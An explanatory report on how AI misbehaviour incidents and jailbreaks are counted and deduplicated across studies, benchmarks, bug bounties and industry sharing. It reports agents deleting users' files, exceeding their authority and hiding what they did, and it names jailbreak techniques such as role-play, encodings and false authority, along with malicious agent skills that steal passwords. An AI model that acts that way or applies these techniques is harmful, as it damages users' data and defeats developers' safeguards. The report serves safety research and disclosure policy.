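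*Scheming in the wild* used a statistical model to estimate that incidents grew by about 47% a month between October and March. Growth did not continue at that rate. If it had, the March peak would have grown to about 70 incidents a day by August.

### Explanations that deduplication cannot test

If the links are right, people posted evidence of many more distinct events in March than in October. AI systems may have misbehaved more often, more people may have used them, or users may have given them different tasks or been more willing to post. Some of the posts could also be fake.

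To account for growth in discussion, the researchers compared the 4.9-fold rise in incidents with two baselines. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. When the researchers adjusted for both in their statistical model, the estimated growth in incidents fell from 47% to about 27% a month. More talk about AI therefore explains some of the growth but probably not all of it.

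Neither baseline measures how many people used AI agents or what they used them for. A complaint about a chatbot's answer usually scores low, but a post about an agent deleting a folder can score higher because the user can photograph the log. If people switched from chatbots to agents, a larger share of posts would score 5 or more, even if the agents had not become any worse.

One critic makes a similar argument in a video, according to a machine-written summary by Summify, attributing the rise since late January mainly to OpenClaw and to how people report problems on social media. The summary is a weak source, but the explanation is plausible. Separate monthly counts for OpenClaw and for older products would help test it. An expert quoted by Common Dreams expects exaggerated marketing to lead more people to use AI for risky tasks, which would also produce more incidents.

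Other users may have become more willing to post about their own agents after the email deletion attracted so much attention. Those posts describe separate events, so merging duplicates should leave them in the count. The observatory warns that its statistics depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to talk about problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

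Fake posts are a separate problem. The researchers consider links to shared chats highly reliable, but anyone can alter a screenshot. They instruct the language model to exclude or penalise jokes, promotions and doubtful evidence, but accept that some false reports may remain. A fake posted by one account adds one incident, and no duplicate check would catch it. Such posts would distort the trend only if their share of the total changed.

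Critics also dispute the label. A commentary on Sify denies that any AI is scheming, cheating or lying. According to the study, many cases could be malfunctions. For example, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, perhaps because it misunderstood the instruction. Reclassifying such cases as malfunctions could greatly reduce the number of scheming-related incidents, even though the events happened.

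The study's significance tests do not distinguish between these explanations. The rise in the daily count has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹², so random day-to-day variation is very unlikely to have caused it. More users or a new product could produce an equally significant result.

### One behaviour, many users

If the same model deletes two users' files in the same way, the study counts two incidents, but a bug tracker might record one defect. Some of the six Claude deletions, for example, may have had a common cause.

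A count of incidents posted on X can rise a great deal without any change in the model. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in one of every 10,000 sessions, and one affected user in 50 posts a screenshot. Then 5 million sessions a month would produce 500 deletions and 10 counted incidents, while 25 million sessions would produce 2,500 deletions and 50 counted incidents. More users would have lost files, but the developer would have the same defect to fix, and the risk per session would be the same. To find out whether models are becoming more likely to misbehave, researchers would need the number of sessions as well as the incident count.

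Other catalogues give very different totals because they use other sources and criteria. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone or hid what it had done. The observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone, about three times as many as Atherton lists for the AI Incident Database from May to July. The OECD monitor counts the observatory's more than 300 July incidents as one, in its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

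## When two jailbreaks count as one in research collections and benchmarks

People who collect jailbreaks have not agreed on what counts as one. They have counted texts, groups of similar texts, techniques, and combinations of techniques, so their totals differ widely.

Even the text of a jailbreak can be counted in more than one way, because many jailbreaks have two parts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls them the exploit, which is the wording meant to defeat the safeguards, and the payload, which is the harmful request. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with many payloads. In one test, the paper paired 32 exploits from one automated method and 24 from another with 50 harmful requests each. The jailbreaks in that test could be counted as 2,800 prompts, 56 exploits or two methods.

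### Five ways to count ten submissions

Suppose a restaurant's chatbot must keep a soup recipe secret, and ten people submit prompts that made it reveal the recipe. The restaurant later updates the chatbot's safeguards twice.

| Submission | Text | Technique | Weakness | Blocked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Role-play | Too much trust in users' claims | First update |
| 2 | Exact copy of A | Role-play | Too much trust in users' claims | First update |
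| 3 | A with one name changed | Role-play | Too much trust in users' claims | First update |
| 4 | B | Role-play | Too much trust in users' claims | First update |
| 5 | C | Role-play | Too much trust in users' claims | Second update |
| 6 | D | False authority | Too much trust in users' claims | First update |
| 7 | Exact copy of D | False authority | Too much trust in users' claims | First update |
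| 8 | E | Encoding | Poor cover outside plain English | Second update |
| 9 | E with two words changed | Encoding | Poor cover outside plain English | Second update |
| 10 | F | Translation | Poor cover outside plain English | Neither |

The ten submissions contain eight different texts, or six if near-identical texts count as one. They use four techniques and exploit two weaknesses. Grouping them by the update that blocked them gives three groups, one for each of the two updates and one for submission 10, which still works.

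Whether a link is an error depends on what is being counted. Joining submissions 1 and 4 is correct when counting techniques but wrong when counting texts.

The first four units are nested, so each one only joins groups from the one before. Grouping by update doesn't fit this pattern, because the second update blocked one role-play prompt together with the two encoding prompts. Grouping by update therefore splits the role-play technique and puts part of it with encoding.

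The units also differ in how much judgment it takes to count them. Anyone can check whether two texts are identical. Matching near-identical texts requires a similarity threshold, and grouping jailbreaks by technique requires a list of categories. Grouping them by weakness requires knowing why the model complied, which is usually a matter of theory. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a hypothesis that safety training fails in two general ways. If every jailbreak exploited one of the two, a collection of thousands would count as at most two.

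### Collections from 2023 and 2024

Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They converted the distance to a similarity score and linked pairs that scored above 0.5. They then used a standard algorithm, Louvain, to find sets of prompts with more links among themselves than chance would produce. This method is less likely than simple chaining to join two large groups because of a single stray link.

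The result was 131 groups, which Shen and colleagues call communities. Most are small, and only 11 have nine or more prompts.

Reporting these 131 communities as 131 techniques would count some techniques more than once and hide others. The name of one well-known persona is among the top ten keywords of at least four of the 11 largest communities, so much of their content would probably be counted as role-play. Another of the 11 combines at least four techniques in the same prompts.

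Rarely shared prompts can still be effective. When Shen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with 129 prompts from outside the 11 largest communities, 16 of them (12%) succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 15 of 55 (27%) from the largest communities. A collector who kept only prompts from the largest communities would have lost those 16, much as someone who keeps one crash per stack hash can lose a rare defect.

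*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) uses logs of real chatbot conversations to group tactics instead of whole prompts. Its largest clusters cover only a small fraction of the tactics. Because one prompt can combine tactics from several clusters, adding up the clusters would count that prompt more than once.

Broad categories leave room for disagreement too. An expert testing *JailbreakHunter* (2024), a program for searching chat logs, compared a new prompt with one already on record. Both used role-play in a similar setting, but the expert classed the new prompt as distinct because the two shared no long passages and, in the expert's view, used different strategies. Someone who treats role-play as one technique would have merged them.

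### What 3,900 jailbreaks represent

Piet and colleagues built a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023 to test programs that detect jailbreaks. Of these, 3,000 were drawn from a pool of only 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for exploits that worked. For each day, they drew ten exploits at random, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing votes, to imitate what people were likely using. Two of the 76 were never drawn, so the other 74 appear about 40 times each on average.

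Piet and colleagues then gave each exploit that lacked a payload its own harmful request, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising common requests. Almost every text in the dataset is therefore different, although the texts use fewer than 1,000 exploits. The 3,000 records are useful for measuring how well a detector copes with typical traffic, but counting each record as a jailbreak gives a total 40 times too high.

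The other 900 or so come from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 records and removed 545 duplicates by comparing the records' sources and times. This rule does not compare texts, so it would presumably keep a prompt copied to another site. Most of the later drop, from 2,674 to about 900, came from excluding prompts that were harmless or worked for only one purpose, rather than from removing duplicates. These exclusions included 1,036 role-play scenarios from a single website.

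They did compare texts to check the dates. If the first 150 characters of a prompt from Shen and colleagues' collection matched one of the 76 JailbreakChat exploits, they treated the prompt as a version of that exploit. The dataset treats the day an exploit gained the most votes as its first appearance, so they dropped matching prompts with earlier dates. This removed 18 prompts. Other matching prompts stayed in, so 18 is the number of date conflicts, not duplicates.

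The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected average 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 2,200 characters at a typical four characters per token, so a rule that compares only the first 150 characters covers roughly 7% of the text. It would match two prompts that begin alike and then use different techniques, and it would miss a copy with a new greeting at the top.

The repeated exploits probably helped the detectors. One detector, retrained every week on its own labels, caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks while flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues attribute this to how slowly universal jailbreaks change. Some of that slowness comes from the sampling, because the daily draw keeps returning exploits the detector has already seen. On the two automated methods, which were not in the data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that led to harmful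 answers.

### Near-identical prompts in benchmarks

Some later benchmarks remove near-identical prompts first. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pools seven public collections and compares prompts by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either. It uses a shortcut similar to blocking to avoid comparing every pair. Removing near-identical prompts is meant to stop lightly modified templates from giving one source or style too much weight. About 43,000 prompts remain, some of which are plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks.

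Repeated jailbreaks can raise or lower a benchmark's success rate. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, of which 40 are copies of one jailbreak that the model refuses. The other 60 are all different, and 30 of them work. The success rate is 30% per prompt, but 30 out of 61, or 49%, per distinct jailbreak. If the repeated jailbreak worked, the two rates would be 70% and 51%.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench are near-identical to others in the set, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. That is at least 234 requests, and the number of distinct requests depends on how they group together. If the 234 formed pairs, the set would contain about 403 distinct requests, and if they formed one large group, about 287. There is no agreed threshold for such comparisons, so *Intent Laundering* uses a set of mathematics problems as a baseline. AdvBench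 has far more duplication than that set, although one would expect a safety test to be more varied.

### Levels of identity in malicious add-ons

Some AI agents can install "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that teach them a task. A malicious skill attacks the person who installs it, for example by stealing passwords, so it is not a jailbreak. But people who collect malicious skills have the same trouble deciding which ones are duplicates. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined malicious skills from 11 public sources and counted them at four levels.

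| Skills that count as one | Malicious skills | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| None, every record counts | 8,414 | 100% |
| Identical content | 7,562 | 90% |
| Identical apart from formatting | 7,539 | 90% |
| Similar structure | 4,588 | 55% |

Identical copies account for 852 surplus records, and one skill appears 54 times. Ignoring formatting differences, such as blank lines and trailing spaces, adds only 23 more surplus records. The choice between the second and third levels therefore barely changes the total, but the fourth level cuts it by almost half.

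To find skills with a similar structure, Wang and colleagues first replaced names, web addresses, file paths and similar details with placeholders. They then scored pairs of skills as

similarity = 0.36 T + 0.28 W + 0.14 L + 0.12 B + 0.10 C.

T is the overlap in three-token sequences, and W compares words, giving rare ones more weight. L is the overlap in the lines that structure the document, B is the overlap in terms for actions such as reading files or sending data, and C measures how far one text contains the other. A score of 0.68 or more links two skills, and skills connected by a chain of links form a family. Wang and colleagues flagged 15 families for possible chaining, including the largest, which has 146 members.

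SkillHarm and SkillSafetyBench have no malicious skill in common, even after Wang and colleagues removed formatting differences. But the two sources are closely related at the family level, where 26 families contain skills from both. These families include 42% of the skills in SkillHarm and 63% of those in SkillSafetyBench.

A language model checked the families by comparing 72 pairs of skills, each pair from the same family, and judged that every pair shared a template. This is some evidence against wrong merges, although even a random sample of that size with no errors would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 4%. The check did not test for missed merges, because the model saw no pairs from different families. Wang and colleagues also warn that a shared template does not mean a shared attack, so 4,588 is not a count of distinct attacks.

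Identical content was not always enough to decide what to count, because 34 skills were labeled malicious in one source and benign in another. Wang and colleagues removed all 34, which left 7,505 skills.

They also measured how much the shared templates inflated detectors' scores. The best detector scored 0.932 out of 1 when they split the skills at random into training and test sets. When they kept each malicious family entirely in one set, the score fell only to 0.916. It fell much further, to 0.665, when the test skills came from sources the detector had never seen.

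### The effective number of jailbreaks

Counting by technique becomes harder when a jailbreak combines several. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI built jailbreaks from a list of 67 components, such as personas, encodings and appeals to authority. In summer 2026, they tested leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field.

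| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 chosen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These totals depend on how many combinations the team tried. The list allows more than 100 million valid ones. If 6.3% of them worked on Grok 4.5, as in the random sample, the model would have over 6 million universal jailbreaks, all made from the same 67 components.

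The chosen combinations produced about six times as many jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 as the random ones did, but they probably didn't expose six times as many weaknesses. The tester reused a small set of effective components, and both kinds of combination worked best against the same models and in the same fields (a rank correlation of 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the tester exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new ones.

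To allow for such overlap, they calculate an effective number of jailbreaks. They first remove any component that every candidate uses. The similarity of candidates u and v is then

ρ(u, v) = (components in both) / (components in either),

which is the Jaccard similarity again, applied to techniques instead of words. Each candidate also gets a weight w, the estimated probability that it would pass both a quick trial and a longer confirmation. The effective number is

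N = (Σ w)² / Σ w(u) · w(v) · ρ(u, v),

where the lower sum runs over all pairs, in both orders, and includes each candidate paired with itself at a similarity of 1.

Suppose ten candidates each have a weight of 1. The numerator is 10² = 100. The denominator has ten terms for candidates paired with themselves and 90 for the other pairs. If the candidates have nothing in common, the denominator is 10 and N is 10. If every two different candidates have a similarity of 0.5, the denominator is 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55 and N is about 1.8. If all ten are identical, the denominator is 100 and N is 1.

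With equal weights and the same similarity for every pair, n candidates have an effective number of

N = n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a similarity of 0.5, 63 jailbreaks count as 1.97 and 385 count as 1.99. The average similarity then matters far more than the number of jailbreaks found.

The effective number also differs from an ordinary count when some jailbreaks have more copies than others. Five copies of one jailbreak and five of an unrelated one give N = 100 / 50 = 2. Nine copies of the first and one of the second give N = 100 / 82, or about 1.2, although there are still two distinct jailbreaks. A developer who read this as "about one jailbreak" might overlook the rare one.

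Timm and colleagues use the correction to estimate an attacker's cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. They divide the effective number calculated without similarity by the one calculated with it, then multiply the cost by the result. For ten equally weighted candidates with a similarity of 0.5, the factor is 10 / 1.8, or 5.5. They argue that ten versions of one idea are like a single, slightly larger needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than ten scattered needles.

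This argument is debatable. If ten of 1,000 candidates work and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes after about 91 attempts on average, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how many jailbreaks would still work if the developer fixed one idea.

Timm and colleagues publish the corrected costs but not the effective numbers, so readers cannot tell from the costs how many distinct jailbreaks the 63 or the 385 represent. For chemical threats, they estimate $102 for Grok 4.5 and $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where they found no universal jailbreak, they give a lower bound of about $14,200.

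### How the list of components changes the answer

The effective number for the same two jailbreaks depends on how finely the list divides techniques and on the other candidates in the test. For example, two jailbreaks might both use role-play but combine it with different encodings. If the list has a single entry for encoding, they have the same components and count as 1. If each encoding has its own entry, they share one component out of three, and the effective number is 2 / (1 + 1/3) = 1.5. If each encoding has its own entry and every other candidate also uses role-play, the method ignores role-play, so the two share no components and count as 2.

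The similarity score also weights every component equally, whether or not it helps the jailbreak succeed. Timm and colleagues found that some components in the random combinations made little difference or lowered the success rate. Suppose two jailbreaks work because of the same role-play, and each also has three useless additions that the other lacks. They share one component out of seven, which gives a similarity of 0.14, so they count as 1.75 jailbreaks even though a developer who fixed the role-play problem would stop both.

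Timm and colleagues do not claim that their list of 67 components is complete, and it excludes methods that adapt to a model's answers. A longer list could raise or lower the effective number for the same set of jailbreaks. Comparisons between models tested on the same combinations are more reliable because the same list applies to each. But a more detailed list could still change one model's number more than another's if that model's jailbreaks differ from one another mainly in details the old list ignored.

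### Why a safeguard update is a weak test of identity

The shared-fix test for crashes can be adapted to jailbreaks by rerunning them after a safeguard update and grouping those that stopped working. The test is less reliable for jailbreaks, partly because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Timm and colleagues found that even the automatic filters that block a request before the model answers it gave different results from run to run on the same requests.

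Suppose an update lowers a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 20%. Someone who tries it five times has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing only failures and may record it as blocked. Getting that chance below 5% takes 14 attempts. Automatic judges can also mistake a success for a failure. Those that Timm and colleagues used missed 24% of the successes that people had identified.

The tester also has to decide how low the success rate must fall. Under the 75% rule for universal jailbreaks, a drop from 76% to 74% would remove a jailbreak from the count, though it would make almost no difference to an attacker.

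An update can also block unrelated jailbreaks at the same time. Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of their 11 largest communities on successive versions of GPT-3.5. On the November 2023 version, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. At five prompts per community, those 39 must come from at least eight communities, but grouping jailbreaks by the update that blocked them would count them all as one.

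Three of the 129 prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time after the same update. The new version refused many of the blocked prompts even when they asked only for 1 + 1, so the safeguard apparently reacted to the exploit's wording rather than to a harmful request. Small changes in wording raised the highest success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. An original and its near-identical copy could therefore end up in different groups, one blocked and the other still working.

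In 2026, Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks before testing them because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts, while the technique still works in a new form.

Whether an update has blocked a jailbreak may also depend on the request. The tester's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Grok 4.5's service also blocked more than 80% of biological requests sent without a jailbreak before they reached the model, but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. A topic filter could have stopped all ten jailbreaks, whatever techniques they used, and some of the same exploits may still work for chemical threats.

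A developer can run a better test than an outsider, who sees only the combined effect of an update. The developer could switch on one safeguard at a time and run each jailbreak many times with the same requests. If every safeguard affects two jailbreaks in the same way, they are more likely to share a weakness. The result still depends on which safeguards the developer has. For example, the restaurant could stop all ten submissions by blocking any reply that contains the soup recipe, but its chatbot would still have both weaknesses.

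## Jailbreak reports sent to bug bounties and shared between AI developers

Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online, report it to the model's developer, or submit it to an independent programme that pays rewards, called bug bounties, for such findings. Anyone who pays bounties needs a rule for repeat submissions. These rules are the closest thing to a working definition of a duplicate jailbreak, but most leave the important terms undefined.

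### How 0DIN pays for repeats

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, accepts jailbreaks of commonly used models made by any developer. It pays up to $500 for low-severity findings, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. Under its terms of 2 October 2026, the payment for a repeat report depends on the severity.

For a low-severity finding, the first person to submit it gets the full bounty, the second gets 50% and the third 20%. Anyone after that shares only the credit. For a finding of medium or higher severity, everyone who submits it within seven days of the first report splits one bounty. If their reports differ in quality, they split the bounty the weaker report would earn, and the person who wrote the better one gets an extra payment. Reports submitted after the seven days earn nothing, because a finding has to be new.

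Three people who report the same $500 jailbreak would therefore receive $500, $250 and $100. Three who report the same $2,500 jailbreak within a week would split $2,500. Either way, 0DIN makes three payments for one jailbreak, so the number of payments is not the number of distinct jailbreaks.

The terms do not define when two submissions are duplicates. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* has three levels at which they could match: category, strategy and technique. A strategy is a general approach, such as changing the context the model sees, and a technique is the specific method, such as an encoding or a fictional scenario. Two submissions with the same strategy but different techniques could count as one jailbreak or two.

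0DIN's public list of disclosures has 31 entries, each with its own page. Four of the titles refer to forensics, including "Forensic Training Scenario" and "Forensic Field Guide". Someone counting strategies might well merge some of these four and get a total below 31.

### A score that rewards breadth

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak tactic a score from 0 to 10:

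score = 10 × (0.25 V + 0.15 M + 0.3 R + 0.3 F).

V is the share of tested developers whose models the tactic defeats, and M is the share of tested models it defeats. R is the share of tested subjects, such as illegal drugs or copyrighted text, on which it works, and is 0 if the tactic cannot be transferred between subjects. F is the average quality of the harmful output.

In 0DIN's example, a tactic works against three of five developers, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an output quality of 80%. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95. If the same tactic worked on only one of the ten models, and so against only one developer, it would score 5.05.

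A missed merge can therefore lower the severity score as well as raise the count. Suppose a tactic with the same R and F works on eight of ten models, from four of five developers. A single report covering all eight models would score 7.6. If two people each report four of the models, from two of the developers, and nobody links their reports, 0DIN would count two jailbreaks, each scoring 6.0.

0DIN also requires a tactic to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, because it has found those models too willing to break content rules. A count of accepted jailbreaks per model could then make some of the weakest models look safer than they are. (The public list does include one jailbreak of Grok alone, so 0DIN may not always have applied this rule.)

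### One technique on ten models

0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* tells researchers to select all the affected models in one submission, so 0DIN can record a technique once even if it works on ten models from ten developers. Of the 31 public disclosures, 29 have titles that begin "Multiple Model".

A researcher who contacts the developers directly would send ten reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for separate reports to each affected organisation, although this request concerns technical flaws rather than jailbreaks. Each developer would correctly record one jailbreak, but adding up their totals would count the same jailbreak ten times.

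Both numbers are useful, because researchers have one technique to understand but ten developers each have to change their own safeguards. 0DIN's total is not comparable with the sum of the developers' totals, because they measure different things.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about duplicates

The large developers mostly reward only the first report, but some of their clearest rules cover ordinary software flaws and exclude jailbreaks.

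| Programme | Accepts jailbreaks | Rule for repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0DIN, low severity | Yes | 50% for the second report, 20% for the third |
| 0DIN, medium severity or higher | Yes | Shared bounty within seven days |
| Anthropic, software | No | Only the first reproducible report earns a bounty |
| Anthropic, biological threats | Yes | Only "novel" jailbreaks earn a bounty |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biological threats | Yes | Full prize only for the first complete success |
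| Google, general | No | Only the first report earns a bounty |

The bounty rules for software that Anthropic published in May 2026 resemble those of a bug tracker. If one underlying issue causes several vulnerabilities, the company pays one bounty for all of them. It was also reworking how Claude Code asks for permission to run commands, and warned that it would probably close new reports of ways around the permission prompt as duplicates if this work would fix them. Reports of different mistakes in the code could therefore count as duplicates because the same planned change would fix them.

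Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 per "novel, universal jailbreak" that reveals detailed information about biological threats, but it does not define "novel". If someone adds a new encoding to a known persona, Anthropic could call the result a new jailbreak or a repeat. The company decides at its own discretion, using an internal rubric to grade the answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of its test questions. At most one jailbreak could win the full prize, even if others used completely different techniques. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the programme would continue privately and raised the reward to $50,000. The announcement does not include a rule for duplicates.

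OpenAI's general security bounty had excluded jailbreaks. In 2024, OpenAI explained that problems with a model's safety "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If that is right, neither a shared fix nor the CVE rule on independent repair can determine which jailbreaks are duplicates.

Google's general rule is to pay the first person who reports a flaw, which it summed up in early 2025 as "First in, best dressed". Its page for researchers, *Duplicates*, describes a person who lost a bounty to someone who had reported the same flaw seconds earlier. But Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounties. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons: a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, a model may have infinitely many, and it is hard to write rules for duplicate jailbreaks that respect the principle of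 paying the first reporter. Brown and Jaycox planned to give researchers grants to work on jailbreaks, partly to find ways of deduplicating them. Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025 and still excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Brown and Jaycox also note that, before any comparison, staff who cannot reproduce a failure cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure "just happens about once every hundred times". That rate is an illustration, not a measurement. If it were accurate, someone who tried ten times would have a 90% chance of missing the failure, and would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

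Which report counts as the first can depend on luck. If staff close one report because they can't reproduce it, then reproduce a later report of the same jailbreak, the later one looks new. In a programme that pays only for reproducible reports, the second finder would get the money instead of the first.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies also pass jailbreaks to each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. The companies in the scheme are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they may use what they receive only for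 safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or test models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members had shared whole repositories of jailbreaks by February 2026, but it does not give the number of jailbreaks. None of these three documents mentions a common identifier or a step for removing duplicates. The members may have a private method, but they have not published one.

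The size of a shared pool of jailbreaks is hard to interpret without a common rule for identifying duplicates. Suppose one company contributes 1,000 jailbreaks and another 800, and 300 are in both collections. The pool has 1,800 records but only 1,500 distinct jailbreaks. The companies could easily find exact copies, but the 300 matches may differ in wording, and one company may record as a single jailbreak what the other records as several.

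Leaving similar reports unmerged may not matter much for the Forum's purpose. A company that trains a filter to recognise jailbreaks benefits from seeing the same technique in many wordings, so it has little reason to merge them. The Forum does warn in general terms against sharing so much low-value information that it overwhelms members, and exact duplicates would add to that problem.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

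In June 2026, a leading model went offline because of a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both for everyone.

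According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government learned that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak. All eight of the other models it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

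The case shows why it is hard to count the models that a jailbreak affects. Anthropic gave Fable 5 unusually strict filters and passes the requests they block to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A request can therefore require a jailbreak on Fable 5 even though Opus 4.8 is allowed to answer it. A count of affected models should include only those whose developers meant them to refuse the request.

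Accounts of the episode also leave the number of jailbreaks unclear. Anthropic describes one method, from Amazon. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mentions reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Neither account establishes whether the researchers all found the same technique.

### Anthropic's severity scale

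After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft Anthropic published in July covers cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
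- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks or targets for which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign CJS-0.

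A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic's draft gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so the same jailbreak would now be CJS-0. Two reports of one jailbreak can therefore have different levels if they arrive years apart, so a difference in level does not show that the reports describe different jailbreaks.

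None of the four axes measures whether a jailbreak is new or how many people have reported it. The closest is discoverability, but a public technique gets the full score on that axis because any attacker can use it, whereas 0DIN's bounty program would reject the same technique as already known.

As with software flaws, several independent reports of a jailbreak suggest that it is easy to find, but the draft does not tell assessors to use this evidence.

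Anthropic compares its proposed jailbreak scale with CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. But software vulnerabilities also have CVE numbers, which identify the flaw a score refers to, and the jailbreak scale has no equivalent. If two companies each report a CJS-3 jailbreak, the scores do not show whether they found the same technique.

Who should own the scale is also an open question. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that practitioners may not trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, which already has a scoring project for AI vulnerabilities.

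### The argument that disclosure is broken

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that many developers have no official way to report a jailbreak, and that most of those with one require a non-disclosure agreement. They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria.

Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google's products have a feedback button, but users can only report a single bad answer with it, not describe a method. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants have to apply and sign an agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from revealing jailbreaks without permission, even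 after the company has fixed them.

The developers' main defence is that jailbreaks differ from ordinary bugs. Google says bounties do not suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and expects to keep finding minor jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They agree that secrecy is useful before a fix, since an attacker could use a published jailbreak immediately, but object that the agreements have no end date.

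Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both have a personal interest in the dispute. Their claim that the agreements mainly protect companies' reputations is hard to verify, but the restrictions are easier to confirm because Anthropic and OpenAI publish them.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel that accepts cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model from anyone. It doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement or pay for reports. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers.

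### What private channels do to the count

People who send jailbreaks to a private programme generally cannot search earlier reports, like those who write to the Linux security list. Suppose 50 researchers test a model, and each has a 10% chance of finding a certain jailbreak before the developer fixes it. On average, the developer will receive five reports, of which about four are rediscoveries. If the researchers could look up the first report, most of the others would probably look for something else.

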